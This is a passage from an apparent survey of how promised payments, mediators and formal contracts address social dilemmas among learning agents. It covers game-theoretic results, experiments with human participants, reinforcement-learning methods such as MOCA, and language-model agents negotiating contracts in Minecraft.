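If each agent promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by holding back. Earlier economists had proposed schemes of this kind. But if agent 2 makes that promise, agent 1 can do better than return it by promising to pay agent 2 a sum of 1.1 for every unit that *either* of them contributes. Not contributing is then dominant for agent 1, because its own contribution would cost it a further 1.1. Agent 2's best reply is to contribute, which gives it 0.1 instead of 0. Agent 1 gets 2.9, compared with 2 if both had contributed.

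To find out when such manipulation rules out an outcome, Jackson and Wilkie define an agent's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it alone could make promises and the agents then played whichever resulting equilibrium was worst for it. They prove that, in a two-agent game, promises can support an outcome only if each agent ends up with at least its solo payoff. Otherwise an agent could cancel the other's promise by promising the same amounts back, and add the promise it would have made alone. In the public goods example, each agent's solo payoff is 3, for a total of 6, but mutual contribution yields a total of only 4, so promises cannot support it. The only equilibria have the agents randomising over their promises, and all of them are inefficient.

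It is easy to read this as a result about every prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't. In a symmetric dilemma, the manipulator's best plan is to defect and pay the other agent to cooperate regardless. Cooperating with a defector costs the other agent P − S, so the manipulator is left with T − (P − S). The plan beats mutual cooperation only if this exceeds R, that is, if

T − R > P − S.

Promises therefore fail to support mutual cooperation in a symmetric dilemma exactly when defecting gains an agent more against a cooperator than against a defector. In the public goods example, the two gains are 2 and 1, because the second unit is worth less than the first. In other symmetric dilemmas, mutual promises of T − R support cooperation, even if the agents are free to promise anything else.

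In the running example both gains are 1, so cooperation survives, but with no margin. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 0.1 instead of 0, manipulation would be profitable. The margin is also zero in every dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the other's by a fixed amount. Many textbook examples are of this type, so they make promised payments look safer than they are in games where a second contribution adds less than the first.

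Outside the prisoner's dilemma, promised payments can either help or hurt efficiency. Jackson and Wilkie describe a coordination game in which both agents get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Agent 1 can promise to pay agent 2 2 if agent 2 chooses A while agent 1 chooses B. Agent 2 then prefers A whatever agent 1 does, so both choose A and agent 1 never has to pay. In another example, an efficient equilibrium gives each agent 2, but each has a solo payoff of 3, which is what it could secure if it alone could make promises. That equilibrium disappears once both agents can make promises.

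Jackson and Wilkie's results are closer to efficiency for three or more agents than for two. Their model assumes no hidden information, no bargaining costs and perfect enforcement, and they trace the two-agent failure entirely to how the agents choose their promises. They therefore do not conclude that two agents cannot reach efficiency. Where freely chosen promises fail, they expect other institutions to emerge, such as limits on what agents may promise or agreements that bind both sides.

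### Requiring consent

In the Chicken example, agent 2 would have refused the promise of 20 if it could. Jackson and Wilkie point out that a recipient can undo a promise by making the same promise in return, but when all promises are simultaneous, it has to guess what it will be promised. *Alternate contracts for side payments* concludes that two players have more equilibria that are efficient in a certain sense when they make binding offers in turn than when they make them simultaneously.

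A simpler remedy is to give each side a veto. *Confining the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2016) models contract negotiations in which participation is either compulsory or voluntary. With two players, all equilibria that meet the paper's consistency requirement are efficient in both cases. With more than two players and voluntary participation, all such equilibria are inefficient in some games. This happens mainly with public goods, because an agent can do better by staying out of the negotiations and benefiting from what the others agree.

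In the four-agent public goods game, the incentive to abstain from an agreement depends on the multiplier. At 1.2, three agents who agreed to invest without the fourth would each lose 0.1, so they wouldn't agree. An abstainer would therefore get 0, and would do better by joining a full agreement, which pays each agent 0.2. If the multiplier is 2, a full agreement is worth 1 to each agent, but three agents investing without the fourth would still gain 0.5 each, and the abstainer would get 1.5. None of the three would leave as well, because two investors only break even. The likely result is a three-agent agreement with a welfare of 3, compared with 4 under full investment. A more productive public good can thus be harder to fund in full by voluntary agreement. The formal contracts in the next section take force only if every party accepts, so no agent can abstain while the others go ahead,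 but any agent can block the contract.

Geffner and colleagues consider giving players a veto. Once all promises are public, every player votes on whether to keep them, and a single vote against cancels them all. The researchers demonstrate the veto on a game in which one player has to be compensated.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

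Without promises, both agents play A, although both playing B would raise welfare from 0 to 7. If agent 1 promises agent 2 a payment of 1 if both play B, that outcome becomes an equilibrium, because agent 2 then gets −2 against B whichever action it takes. Agent 1 has no reason to offer more, so agent 2 would end up worse off than if promises had been impossible. A veto protects agent 2 by letting it insist on a promise of 6, which leaves agent 1 with 4 and agent 2 with 3, and vote to cancel anything else. Knowing this, agent 1 does best to promise 6.

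With the veto, agents can reach any division of the maximum welfare that leaves everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. But Geffner and colleagues consider the veto unrealistic because it lets agents nullify commitments that were supposed to be binding, so they look for a procedure that achieves almost as much without it.

### Small promises over many rounds

Their solution is to limit the size of promises. It resembles disarmament talks, in which each side gives up a few weapons at a time so that neither is ever exposed to a sudden attack. The agents repeat the following steps:

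1. Each agent promises payments for any outcomes it likes, up to a fixed cap for each outcome. It can promise to pay other agents or to destroy some of its own reward.
2. The promises become public and binding.
3. The agents vote on whether to hold another round, which requires unanimous consent. If anyone refuses, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

In the A/B game with a cap of 1, agent 1 uses each of six rounds to promise agent 2 one more unit if both play B. This moves the payoffs for that outcome from (10, −3) to (4, 3). The agents then stop making promises and play B. If either deviates by making a different promise or stopping early, both end the promising phase and play A, for a payoff of 0 each.

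The cap makes this threat credible. An agent that leaves mutual A on its own drops from 0 to −2. A single agent can narrow that gap by at most 1 per round, so mutual A is still an equilibrium right after any deviation, and the other agent can fall back on it. In Chicken, the same cap would stop agent 1 from committing itself to go straight. Agent 1 would need twelve rounds to promise more than 11, and after it promised the first unit, agent 2 could end the phase and go straight. Swerving would still be agent 1's better reply, so it would swerve and get 0 instead of 1.

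Geffner and colleagues prove a general theorem for finite games. If a division of the maximum welfare gives every agent strictly more than it gets in some non-degenerate Nash equilibrium of the original game, then for some cap the many-round game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly this division. A Nash equilibrium is non-degenerate if every action that an agent doesn't use is strictly worse than the ones it does use, and if the equations that fix the agents' probabilities have a solution that shifts only slightly when the payoffs do. Most equilibria are non-degenerate, including mutual defection in the running example.

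The condition is needed because agents can't use an equilibrium as a threat if a small promise can eliminate it. Geffner and colleagues construct a game with an equilibrium in which both agents get 5, but each is indifferent between its equilibrium action and another one. If agent 1 promises a tiny payment, this equilibrium disappears, and the agents end up at an outcome worth at least 9 to agent 1 and about 2 to agent 2. Agent 2 can't return to the old equilibrium, so agent 1 can cheat without being punished.

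A second theorem covers agents that can't pay each other and can only promise to destroy their own reward. They can still reach any outcome that is strictly better for everyone than an existing equilibrium. In the running example, each agent would promise to destroy part of its reward if it defects on a cooperator, and would increase the promised amount in small steps. Once the amount reaches 1, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and neither agent destroys anything on the way. For software agents, this might be easier to arrange than payments because it needs only a deposit that somebody can confiscate.

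Both theorems prove that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents would find it. In the running example, the first theorem covers every division of −2 that gives each agent more than −2, such as (−1, −1) or (−0.1, −1.9). Agents that hope for different divisions may fail to agree on any. Stopping immediately and defecting also remains an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee convergence. They suggest a default rule, such as an equal split of the gains, and argue that bad equilibria can't be much worse than the original ones because anyone can stop after the first small promises. They also cite evidence that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives are aligned, but this tendency may not carry over to reinforcement learners.

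The number of rounds is also a practical obstacle. It grows in proportion to the number of agents, the size of the rewards and the number of actions, and halving the cap doubles it. The proof shows that a small enough cap exists but doesn't give a usable figure for it.

### Payments for keeping to a plan

Another way to prevent manipulation is to restrict what a promise can depend on. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026), the agents start from a plan that gives each of them a strategy. Agent *i* can promise agent *j* a single amount, which *j* receives if it follows its assigned strategy. The payment doesn't depend on what *i* does, so agent 1 in Chicken could not use it to penalise itself for swerving.

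Liu and colleagues call a plan and a set of payments a self-enforcing transfer equilibrium if they meet two conditions. The first, stability, concerns the recipient. For every agent,

(best reward from deviating) ≤ (reward from the plan) + (payments received for keeping to it).

An agent's own promises don't appear here, because it owes them whether or not it deviates. The second condition, compatibility, is that an agent's payments to any group of others must not exceed the most it could lose if that group abandoned the plan. Otherwise, it would do better to withdraw the payments and accept the consequences.

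If the plan for the running example is mutual cooperation, stability requires a payment of at least 1, since 0 ≤ −1 + 1. Compatibility requires a payment of at most 2, the difference between −1 and −3. Any payment from 1 to 2 therefore works, the same range as in Coase's bargain.

The main result of Liu and colleagues is a proof that payments can support any welfare-maximising plan in a polymatrix game, where each agent plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and adds up the rewards. Every two-player game is a simple case. Each agent promises to pay each neighbour the most it could lose if that neighbour deviated. An agent that deviates forfeits the payments promised to it, so it has to count the harm to its neighbours as well as its own gain. No deviation from a welfare-maximising plan can raise the total reward, so no agent can gain more by deviating than it would forfeit.

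The same idea gives a learning rule. In each round, the agents choose actions, with some random exploration. Each agent then pays every neighbour the reward it got from their game minus the lowest reward the neighbour could have left it with. Finally, each agent adjusts its strategy towards whatever increased its reward plus the payments it received.

In the running example, an agent that has just cooperated gets −1 if its partner cooperated and −3 otherwise, so it pays a cooperating partner 2. An agent that has defected gets 0 or −2 and also pays 2. If agent 1 cooperates with probability *p* and agent 2 with probability *q*, agent 1's expected reward was 2*q* − *p* − 2 without payments. It now receives 2 whenever it cooperates, so it follows the slope of

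2*q* + *p* − 2,

which rises with *p*. Both agents learn to cooperate, and each needs to know only its own rewards and its partner's actions. Jackson and Wilkie's agents, by comparison, need to know each other's rewards, and an agent that wants to specify a payment for every joint outcome faces a list that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the example suggests. After *T* rounds, at least one of the strategy profiles the agents have passed through is close to an equilibrium. The bound on the expected gain from deviating shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. The agents also approach a stationary point of welfare, where no small change of strategy improves welfare, but this point may not be the maximum. Finding the maximum welfare in a polymatrix game is computationally intractable in general, whereas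 Liu and colleagues' method can compute an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy.

The rule also fixes what each agent pays. In the running example, agents pay 2 where 1 would be enough, and they adjust their strategies without counting what they paid. LIO, the learner from the previous section that trains its own incentive function, similarly separates strategy updates from payments. An owner who could set the payments separately might try to lower them, but Liu and colleagues do not study agents that learn to do this.

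### Why full stability needs a mediator

Stability and compatibility each rule out one kind of deviation, but an agent can also combine the two deviations by withdrawing its payments and then changing its own action accordingly. The following game, in which agent 1 decides whether to invest with agent 2, shows how an agent can gain by doing this.

| | Agent 2 is honest | Agent 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
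| Agent 1 invests | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Agent 1 stays out | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Welfare is highest when agent 1 invests and agent 2 is honest. Agent 2 gains 2 by cheating, so agent 1 has to promise it at least 2 to be honest. This promise satisfies compatibility because an investor who is cheated loses 3. But paying 2 leaves agent 1 with only 1, so it does better to withdraw the promise and stay out, which guarantees it 2. Agent 2 can't fix this by promising a payment in return, because honesty earns it 0 whether or not agent 1 invests, so it does better to keep the money.

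Liu and colleagues prove that some games have a unique welfare-maximising plan that no set of these payments can make a Nash equilibrium of the full two-stage game. The payments can guarantee only an equilibrium of the agent normal form, a version of the game that treats each decision as if a separate agent made it. In that version, nobody can change the payments and the action together. Real agents make both decisions, so this is a serious limitation. In the running example, an agent gains nothing by changing both, because withdrawing its payment and defecting gives it −2, and keeping to the plan never gives it less.

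To close the gap, Liu and colleagues add a mediator with legal power to enforce its offers. The mediator announces a plan and a net payment for each agent, and the payments add up to zero. An agent that accepts must both pay its amount and follow its part of the plan, and an agent that declines does neither. In the investment game, the mediator could ask agent 1 to invest and pay 0.5, and agent 2 to be honest and receive 0.5. Agent 1 then gets 2.5, compared with the 2 it can secure alone. Agent 2 gets 0.5, compared with the 0 it gets if agent 1 stays out. The payment can be far below 2 because agent 2 is no longer free to cheat once it has accepted, so agent 1 doesn't have to offer more than agent 2 would gain by cheating.

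In any finite game, payments with this mediator can support any plan whose welfare is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium. The resulting equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium but not necessarily a subgame-perfect one. It depends on the threat that if one agent refuses, the others will hold that agent to the lowest payoff they can, even if doing so lowers their own payoffs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this threat may not be credible.

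Even without the mediator, the self-enforcing version needs somebody to hold the payments in escrow and check that each recipient followed the plan. Checking is simple if the plan is always to cooperate, but if the plan calls for a random choice, nobody can tell from a single action whether the agent used the right probabilities.

### Experiments with people

Economists tested promised payments on human participants long before anyone tried them on learning agents. Andreoni and Varian (1999) ran the first test with the prisoner's dilemma, in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*. Each participant could offer to pay the other for cooperating before they played the game. One player got 6 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 9 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The other got 7, 4, 11 and 0 respectively.

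In theory, the first player should offer 4 and the second 3. These offers leave both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as promises of exactly 1 do in the running example. If offers must be whole numbers, 5 and 4 are also an equilibrium, and they make cooperation dominant. The cooperation rate rose from 26% without offers to 50% with them. Andreoni and Varian called the support for the mechanism encouraging, and also saw some evidence that participants had their own tastes for cooperation and equity.

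Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, made the task harder by choosing three asymmetric dilemmas in which P − S is larger than T − R for both players. The offers that theory predicts are then large enough to make cooperation the better reply to a cooperator, but not to a defector. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium of the second stage, which resembles a Stag Hunt. In their first game, mutual cooperation pays 40 and 52, and mutual defection pays 28 and 24. If the players offer 12 and 16, the first player gets 44 by cooperating with a cooperator and 40 by defecting. Against a defector, the first player gets 24 by cooperating and 28 by defecting.

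The experiment had nine sessions of 16 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Charness and colleagues recruited students with high grades or majors in mathematics or science, so that participants would be more likely to find the equilibrium offers. For each game, two sessions allowed offers and one did not. Participants played 25 rounds with changing partners from a group of four. In sessions with offers, they saw both offers before choosing an action.

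| | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

With offers, cooperation at least tripled in every game, but it still ranged from well under half to about two thirds. It fell short partly because about a third of the pairs of offers were too small to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and otherwise because participants defected even when the offers were sufficient. When the offers were the size that theory predicts, both players cooperated in 54%, 60% and 29% of cases in the three games.

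The size of the offers mattered in ways that the theory doesn't predict. Offers that only just compensated the other player for cooperating led to much less cooperation than offers that left something over. Cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points higher when both players were strictly better off cooperating with a cooperator than when at least one was indifferent. This is a problem for the equilibrium analysis, in which a payer always offers the minimum. Participants also cooperated more when they were offered more, but the amount they had offered the other player had no significant effect on their own cooperation.

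Mutual cooperation was most common when the two offers were equal. In the first game, players who made equal offers in the predicted range both cooperated 77% of the time. With unequal offers, the rate was 52% when the offers narrowed the gap between the players' final payoffs and 40% when they widened it. Equal offers may have signaled that both players had the same outcome in mind, which helps when the second stage has two equilibria.

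Participants could pay only for the other player's cooperation, so neither experiment tested the kind of promise that causes trouble in Chicken. The experiments support the narrower claim that people use simple rewards for cooperation, and respond to them, when the experimenter guarantees payment. A designer could impose the same restriction on software agents by accepting only promises that depend on the recipient's action. The restriction loses much of its benefit if users choose the payment rules for their learning agents, as in the work of Kolumbus and colleagues, because the users can then manipulate the game on their agents' behalf.

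## Formal contracts that all parties accept

A promise of payment binds only the agent that makes it. The recipient cannot refuse it and, as the Chicken example showed, can end up worse off. A formal contract takes effect only if every party accepts it. *Get It in Writing*, by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, is the source of the running example and brought such contracts to reinforcement learning by adding a negotiation stage to a Markov game.

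### How the agents negotiate

A contract has two parts. The transfer rule takes the current state and the agents' actions and returns an amount that each agent pays or receives. The signing payment changes hands once, when the contract takes force. Both add up to zero across the agents, so a contract moves reward around without creating or destroying any. Negotiation then goes as follows:

1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from the contract space, which is the set of contracts that the designer permits.
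2. Each of the other agents accepts or refuses.
3. If all accept, the agents play the game with the transfers added to their rewards. If anyone refuses, the contract is void and they play the original game.

A contract changes only the agents' rewards, and they can still choose any action. In the running example, agent 1 might propose that any agent that defects pays the other 1.5, with no signing payment.

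| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Agent 1 defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now dominant. Against a cooperator, an agent gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. With a fine of *f*, switching from cooperation to defection changes an agent's payoff by 1 − *f* whatever the other agent does, so any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant. Both agents accept the contract, since each expects −1 with it and −2 without it, and neither pays the fine because both cooperate.

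Two promises of 1.5 for cooperating would produce the same table. But each agent would gain by lowering its own promise towards 1, whereas a contract fixes both amounts at once. The proposer also has no reason to keep the fine low, because nobody pays it when both cooperate. Setting the fine above the minimum needed may matter in practice, since people in the experiments by Charness and colleagues cooperated far less when an offer only just compensated them.

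### Why every equilibrium maximises welfare

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that in a fully observed Markov game with this negotiation stage, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises welfare, provided that the contract space is rich enough and contracts can detect deviations. By contrast, the many-round procedure of Geffner and colleagues allows bad equilibria as well as good ones.

The proof starts with the case where an agent refuses the contract. The agents then play an equilibrium of the original game, which gives agent *i* an expected reward *V*ᵢ. This fallback is credible because self-interested agents would play it without a contract. Let *W*\* be the highest welfare the agents could achieve together.

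**A ceiling on the proposer's reward.** Every other agent can refuse, so in equilibrium each gets at least *V*ᵢ. Transfers create no reward, so the total is at most *W*\*. The proposer can therefore get no more than

*W*\* − (sum of *V*ᵢ over the other agents).

In the running example, *W*\* is −2 and agent 2's fallback is −2, so agent 1 can get at most 0.

The proposer can achieve the maximum welfare, *W*\*, with a contract that fines any agent for departing from a welfare-maximising plan. The plan must cover every state, including those reached only after a deviation. Each fine goes to the other agents and exceeds anything the deviator could gain over the rest of the game. The fines an agent pays depend only on its own actions, so following the plan is its best choice whatever the others do. Signing payments then adjust each acceptor's total to exactly *V*ᵢ, and the proposer keeps the rest.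 In the running example, agent 1 proposes the fine of 1.5 and asks agent 2 for 1 on signing. Both cooperate, leaving agent 1 with 0 and agent 2 with −2.

**Indifferent agents.** If agent 1 asks for 1, agent 2 gets −2 whether or not it signs, so it loses nothing by refusing. If agent 1 asked for 0.99 instead, agent 2 would gain 0.01 by signing and would accept. The same holds at 0.999, so agent 1 can secure any payoff below 0. If agent 2 accepted every request below 1 but refused 1, agent 1 could improve on any accepted request by asking for slightly more, so it would have no best offer. An equilibrium requires a best offer, so in equilibrium agent 2 must accept a request for 1.

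The conclusion follows from the proposer's self-interest. The proposer can secure any payoff below the ceiling, so in equilibrium it must receive the ceiling itself, which is possible only if the group's total is *W*\*. If an equilibrium wasted welfare, the proposer could gain by making a different offer.

Contracts also work in a dilemma where promises failed. In Jackson and Wilkie's public goods example, an agent could get 2.9 by manipulating promises. This ruled out mutual contribution, which would give each agent only 2. In the same game, an agent proposing a contract would set a fine above 2 for not contributing and ask the other agent to pay 2 on signing. The proposer would then get 4, which is more than it could get through manipulation.

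### What the proof takes for granted

The contract in the proof prescribes an action for every state of the world, and few real contracts are that detailed. Suppose that half of all days are as in the running example, but on the other half cooperating still costs 1 but brings the other agent nothing. The agents can see which kind of day it is, but the contract cannot refer to it. On either kind of day, an agent gains 1 by defecting, so any contract that induces cooperation on the useful days also induces it on the useless ones. Each act of cooperation adds 1 to welfare on a useful day and subtracts 1 on a useless day. Average welfare is therefore −4 with any contract or none, while the best the agents could do, by cooperating only on useful days, is −3.

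Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, build a general argument on cases of this kind. They group states of the world that a contract cannot distinguish into cells, and call a cell incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states. They prove that self-interested agents lose welfare under every mechanism the paper considers. The proof is short because it assumes that, in some states with positive probability, no welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium under the mechanism, and the loss follows directly. Huang and colleagues concede that this assumption fails if contracts can cover every contingency or attach unlimited transfers to the right outcome. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem on formal contracts, because it applies where the theorem's premise fails. They argue that this is the normal situation.

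Their remedy is to make each agent maximise its own reward plus a multiple λ of welfare. In the example with two kinds of day, an agent with λ above 1 would cooperate on the useful days and defect on the others, without a contract. But owners would again have no reason to deploy such agents.

A weaker result holds for contract spaces that are not rich enough for the theorem. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, shows that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare, even when agents observe only part of the state. This is plausible because, if signing payments let the proposer collect whatever a contract adds to total welfare, it will choose the permitted contract that adds the most, and permitting more contracts cannot make the best one worse. Promised payments lack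 this property, as Jackson and Wilkie's examples showed. Haupt and colleagues conclude that a designer no longer needs to consider incentives when choosing a contract space. The remaining tradeoff is between the value of a larger space and the difficulty of exploring it.

This reasoning requires the proposer to predict what the others will accept, and private information can prevent that. Suppose there is a 20% chance that agent 2 loses an extra 0.6 by cooperating, that agent 1 can't tell whether this is the case, and that the fine is large enough to work either way. Agent 2 then usually gains 1 from the contract but sometimes only 0.4. If agent 1 asks for a payment of 0.4 on signing, agent 2 always accepts and agent 1 gains 1.4. If agent 1 asks for 1, it gains 2 with a probability of 80%, or 1.6 on average. Agent 1 therefore does better by asking for 1, and one negotiation in five fails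 although both agents could have gained. With full information, as the original theorem assumes, agent 1 would adjust its demand and no negotiation would fail.

For a contract to work, it must also be possible to detect deviations and identify who deviated. Suppose a contract in the running example can depend only on how many agents defected. If exactly one did, the contract moves the same amount *t* from agent 1 to agent 2, whichever agent defected. Deterring agent 1 from defecting alone requires *t* to be at least 1, but deterring agent 2 requires a transfer in the other direction, with *t* at most −1, so no value of *t* deters both. A rule that destroyed reward could fine both agents without identifying the defector, but a contract's transfers must add up to zero.

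The last premise is that only one agent proposes a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which the theorem fails with two proposers. The proof relies on an agent that can replace a wasteful outcome by offering a better contract, and with two proposers it is possible that neither can do this alone. For instance, suppose both agents write a contract at the same time and are bound only if the two versions are identical. If each expects the other to propose nothing, neither gains by proposing something, and both defect.

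### Who gets the gains, and who can block them

With a single proposer, the theorem guarantees that total welfare is as high as possible and that the proposer gets all the gains. In the running example, the contract raises welfare by 2, and agent 1 gets all of it. In the four-agent public goods game with a multiplier of 1.2, full investment raises total welfare by 0.8, and the proposer can keep all of this by charging the other three agents 0.2 each. They accept because the proposer makes one final offer and refusing it would leave them no better off.

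Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that maximising welfare does not make an outcome fair. No agent does worse than in the original game, but that is a weak standard if the original game was already unfair to someone. A designer can also change who has the power to propose. If a coin toss picks the proposer in the running example, each agent gets −1 on average, although each encounter is still one-sided. If agent 2 can answer agent 1's offer with a final offer of its own, agent 2 takes the surplus instead.

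A designer can also build fairness into the choice of contract. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026), a principal, which pays agents to act in its interest, chooses the contract. When the principal's objective also included fairness, it learned to offer all agents the same linear contract, under which pay rises in proportion to results. This equalised outcomes in a sequential social dilemma with no loss of efficiency.

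In larger groups, requiring everyone's consent also removes the reward for staying out. In the four-agent public goods game with a multiplier of 2, an agent that invests nothing while the other three invest gets 1.5. If a contract needs all four signatures, that agent's refusal cancels the agreement, and the agent gets 0. It gets 1 if it signs a contract that shares the gains equally, so it signs.

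This works only if a refusal ends the negotiation. Once the fourth agent has refused, the other three would like to sign a new contract without it. If the fourth expects this, refusing is worth 1.5 again. The group therefore needs a way to commit to rejecting an agreement that would still benefit most of its members.

Requiring unanimity also makes agreement fragile when agents make mistakes, as learning agents often do. If each acceptor mistakenly refuses a good contract 5% of the time, two agents reach agreement in 95% of negotiations, four agents in about 86% and eight agents in about 70%. A single faulty or hostile agent can block every agreement. The theorem excludes these cases by assuming that all agents respond optimally.

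### Learning to sign

The theorem describes agents that already know what every contract would lead to, but reinforcement learners have to find this out. If they learn to negotiate and to play at the same time, each task disrupts the other. In Harvest, an untrained agent under a contract that fines careless picking will pick carelessly and pay many fines. It learns that signing is bad and begins to refuse. It then gets no practice under the contract, so it never discovers that restraint would have made signing worthwhile.

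Christoffersen and colleagues' method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), deals with this by separating the two tasks. In the first phase, the training program draws contracts at random from the contract space and imposes them without negotiation, and the agents learn to play under each one. Each agent's input includes the contract's terms, so one policy learns to behave under a range of contracts. The name refers to multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a single policy similarly learns to serve many weightings of several goals.

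In the second phase, the agents stop changing how they play and learn only which contracts to propose and accept. A proposal now has predictable consequences because the agents already know how to play under it. The proposer looks for the contract that is best for itself among those the others will sign, which is close to the one-shot negotiation in the theorem.

The method requires someone who can impose contracts on all the agents during the first phase, including contracts that no agent would have accepted. This is easy for a researcher who trains all the agents in one simulator, but companies that train their agents separately would first have to agree on a common set of contracts to practise under.

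### What the contracts achieved

The experiments covered two single-move games and three that run for many steps. For each game, people wrote the contract and left one quantity unspecified.

| Game | What the contract does |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Agents that defect pay the others |
| Public goods | Agents pay the others for whatever they do not invest |
| Harvest | Agents that pick apples in sparse areas pay the others |
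| Cleanup | Agents that clean receive payment from the others |
| Emergency Merge | An ambulance pays the cars in front for letting it go first |

The agents negotiated only the size of the payment. For public goods, an agent that withholds one unit from a group of *N* gains 1 − 1.2/*N*, so the charge per unit must exceed 0.4 with two agents, 0.7 with four and 0.85 with eight. A charge of 1 is enough for a group of any size, whereas the fixed shares of Willis and colleagues become much more burdensome as groups grow.

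Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents, ran each method five times and compared MOCA with four alternatives:

- In separate training, each agent learns selfishly without any device.
- In joint training, a single learner controls all the agents and maximises welfare.
- In gifting, agents can make gifts during play.
- Plain contracting uses the same negotiation stage as MOCA but trains negotiation and play together.

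Separate training shows how bad the dilemma is, and gifting shows what agents can achieve without commitment. Plain contracting has the same equilibria as MOCA, so any difference in performance between them comes from the difficulty of learning.

MOCA generally achieved higher welfare than selfish training, gifting and plain contracting, with exceptions in two-agent Harvest and the public goods game. In two-agent Harvest, which posed hardly any dilemma, selfish training beat joint training. Joint training can in principle do anything that selfish agents can, but it can also fail to find the best policy, so it is not a reliable ceiling for the other methods. In the public goods game, any device can add at most 0.2 per agent, so a small learning error can cancel much of the benefit.

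The results support the claim that self-interested learners will accept a good contract and then comply with it, at least when the simulator carries out the transfers. They are weaker evidence that agents can invent such a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues describe their contracts as hand-engineered, and the form they chose already contains most of the insight into each dilemma. In Harvest, for example, someone first had to understand that picking in sparse areas destroys the orchard, which left the agent to choose only the size of the fine.

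Restricting the contract to a single number also departs from the proof, which uses a fine to secure cooperation and a signing payment to divide the gains. Agents that can negotiate only one amount may have to use it for both purposes. This is harmless in the prisoner's dilemma because nobody pays the fine when both cooperate. In Cleanup, however, the payments for cleaning are income for the cleaner, so a harvester that proposes the contract has an incentive to offer the lowest payment that will still get the water cleaned.

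### Contracts in Minecraft

Several of the same researchers later let agents write the contract themselves. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) used Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by prompting a language model. They let two of these agents negotiate in ordinary language and added a judge to assess how the contract applied to what the agents did. The agents then used the judge's feedback to revise their behaviour.

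In Double-Vein, one of the two tasks, the agents mine iron and diamonds, and each values the two ores differently. Only one agent has a pickaxe that can mine diamond. Without a contract, each agent took ore for its own benefit, and some ore ended up with the agent that valued it less. In the published negotiation, the agents Gizmo and Glitch immediately agreed that Gizmo would mine all the iron, worth 48 emeralds to it, and Glitch would mine all the diamonds, worth 30 emeralds to it. This fixed their total at 78 emeralds, and they bargained only over how much Gizmo should pay Glitch.

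| Offer | Payment | Gizmo ends with | Glitch ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo's first | 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Glitch's first | 14 | 34 | 44 |
| Gizmo's second | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Glitch's second, accepted | 11 | 37 | 41 |

Glitch called its demand for a payment of 14 an equal split, because it had added the payment to its own total without subtracting it from Gizmo's. Gizmo corrected the arithmetic and offered an exactly equal split. Glitch then asked for 11, arguing that diamonds take more effort to mine, and Gizmo agreed.

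This outcome is far from the theorem's, in which the last proposer takes the whole surplus. Glitch made the final offer but asked for only 2 emeralds more than an equal split would have given it, and both agents appealed to fairness throughout. One transcript cannot establish how such agents usually bargain, but it suggests that the theorem's result depends on agents being as single-minded as the theory assumes, and models trained on human writing may not be.

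The other task was a version of Cleanup in which giant mushrooms regrow only while the river contains fewer than seven blocks of slime. Yocum and colleagues show two contracts that the agents wrote for it, both better than having no contract. The better one assigned one agent permanently to cleaning and the other to harvesting. The second contract made them swap jobs regularly, and welfare was lower because they lost time switching. Here the agents did design the form of the contract as well as its size. The experiments were preliminary, with two agents and only a few contracts.

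### Binding actions instead of rewards

Under all the contracts so far, an agent can break the agreed plan and incur the penalty. An earlier design, in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020), lets two agents agree on specific actions, which the simulator then forces them to take.

Their test was a game called Gifting (unrelated to the gifting device). Three players start with five chips each in their own colour. On its turn, a player must take one of its own chips and either give it to another player or discard it. When nobody has chips of their own colour left, the player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. A gift only helps a rival, so discarding everything is an equilibrium, in which all three tie and get 1/3 each. But two players that exchange chips beat the third and get 1/2 each. Each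 would gain even more by accepting a chip and giving nothing back, so the pair faces a social dilemma.

Ordinary independent learners soon stopped giving and settled on the three-way tie. They could learn to exchange with a partner that reciprocated, but they could not develop reciprocity on their own. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one player with a program that copied the first player's behaviour, the first player learned to give and the two tied for the win.

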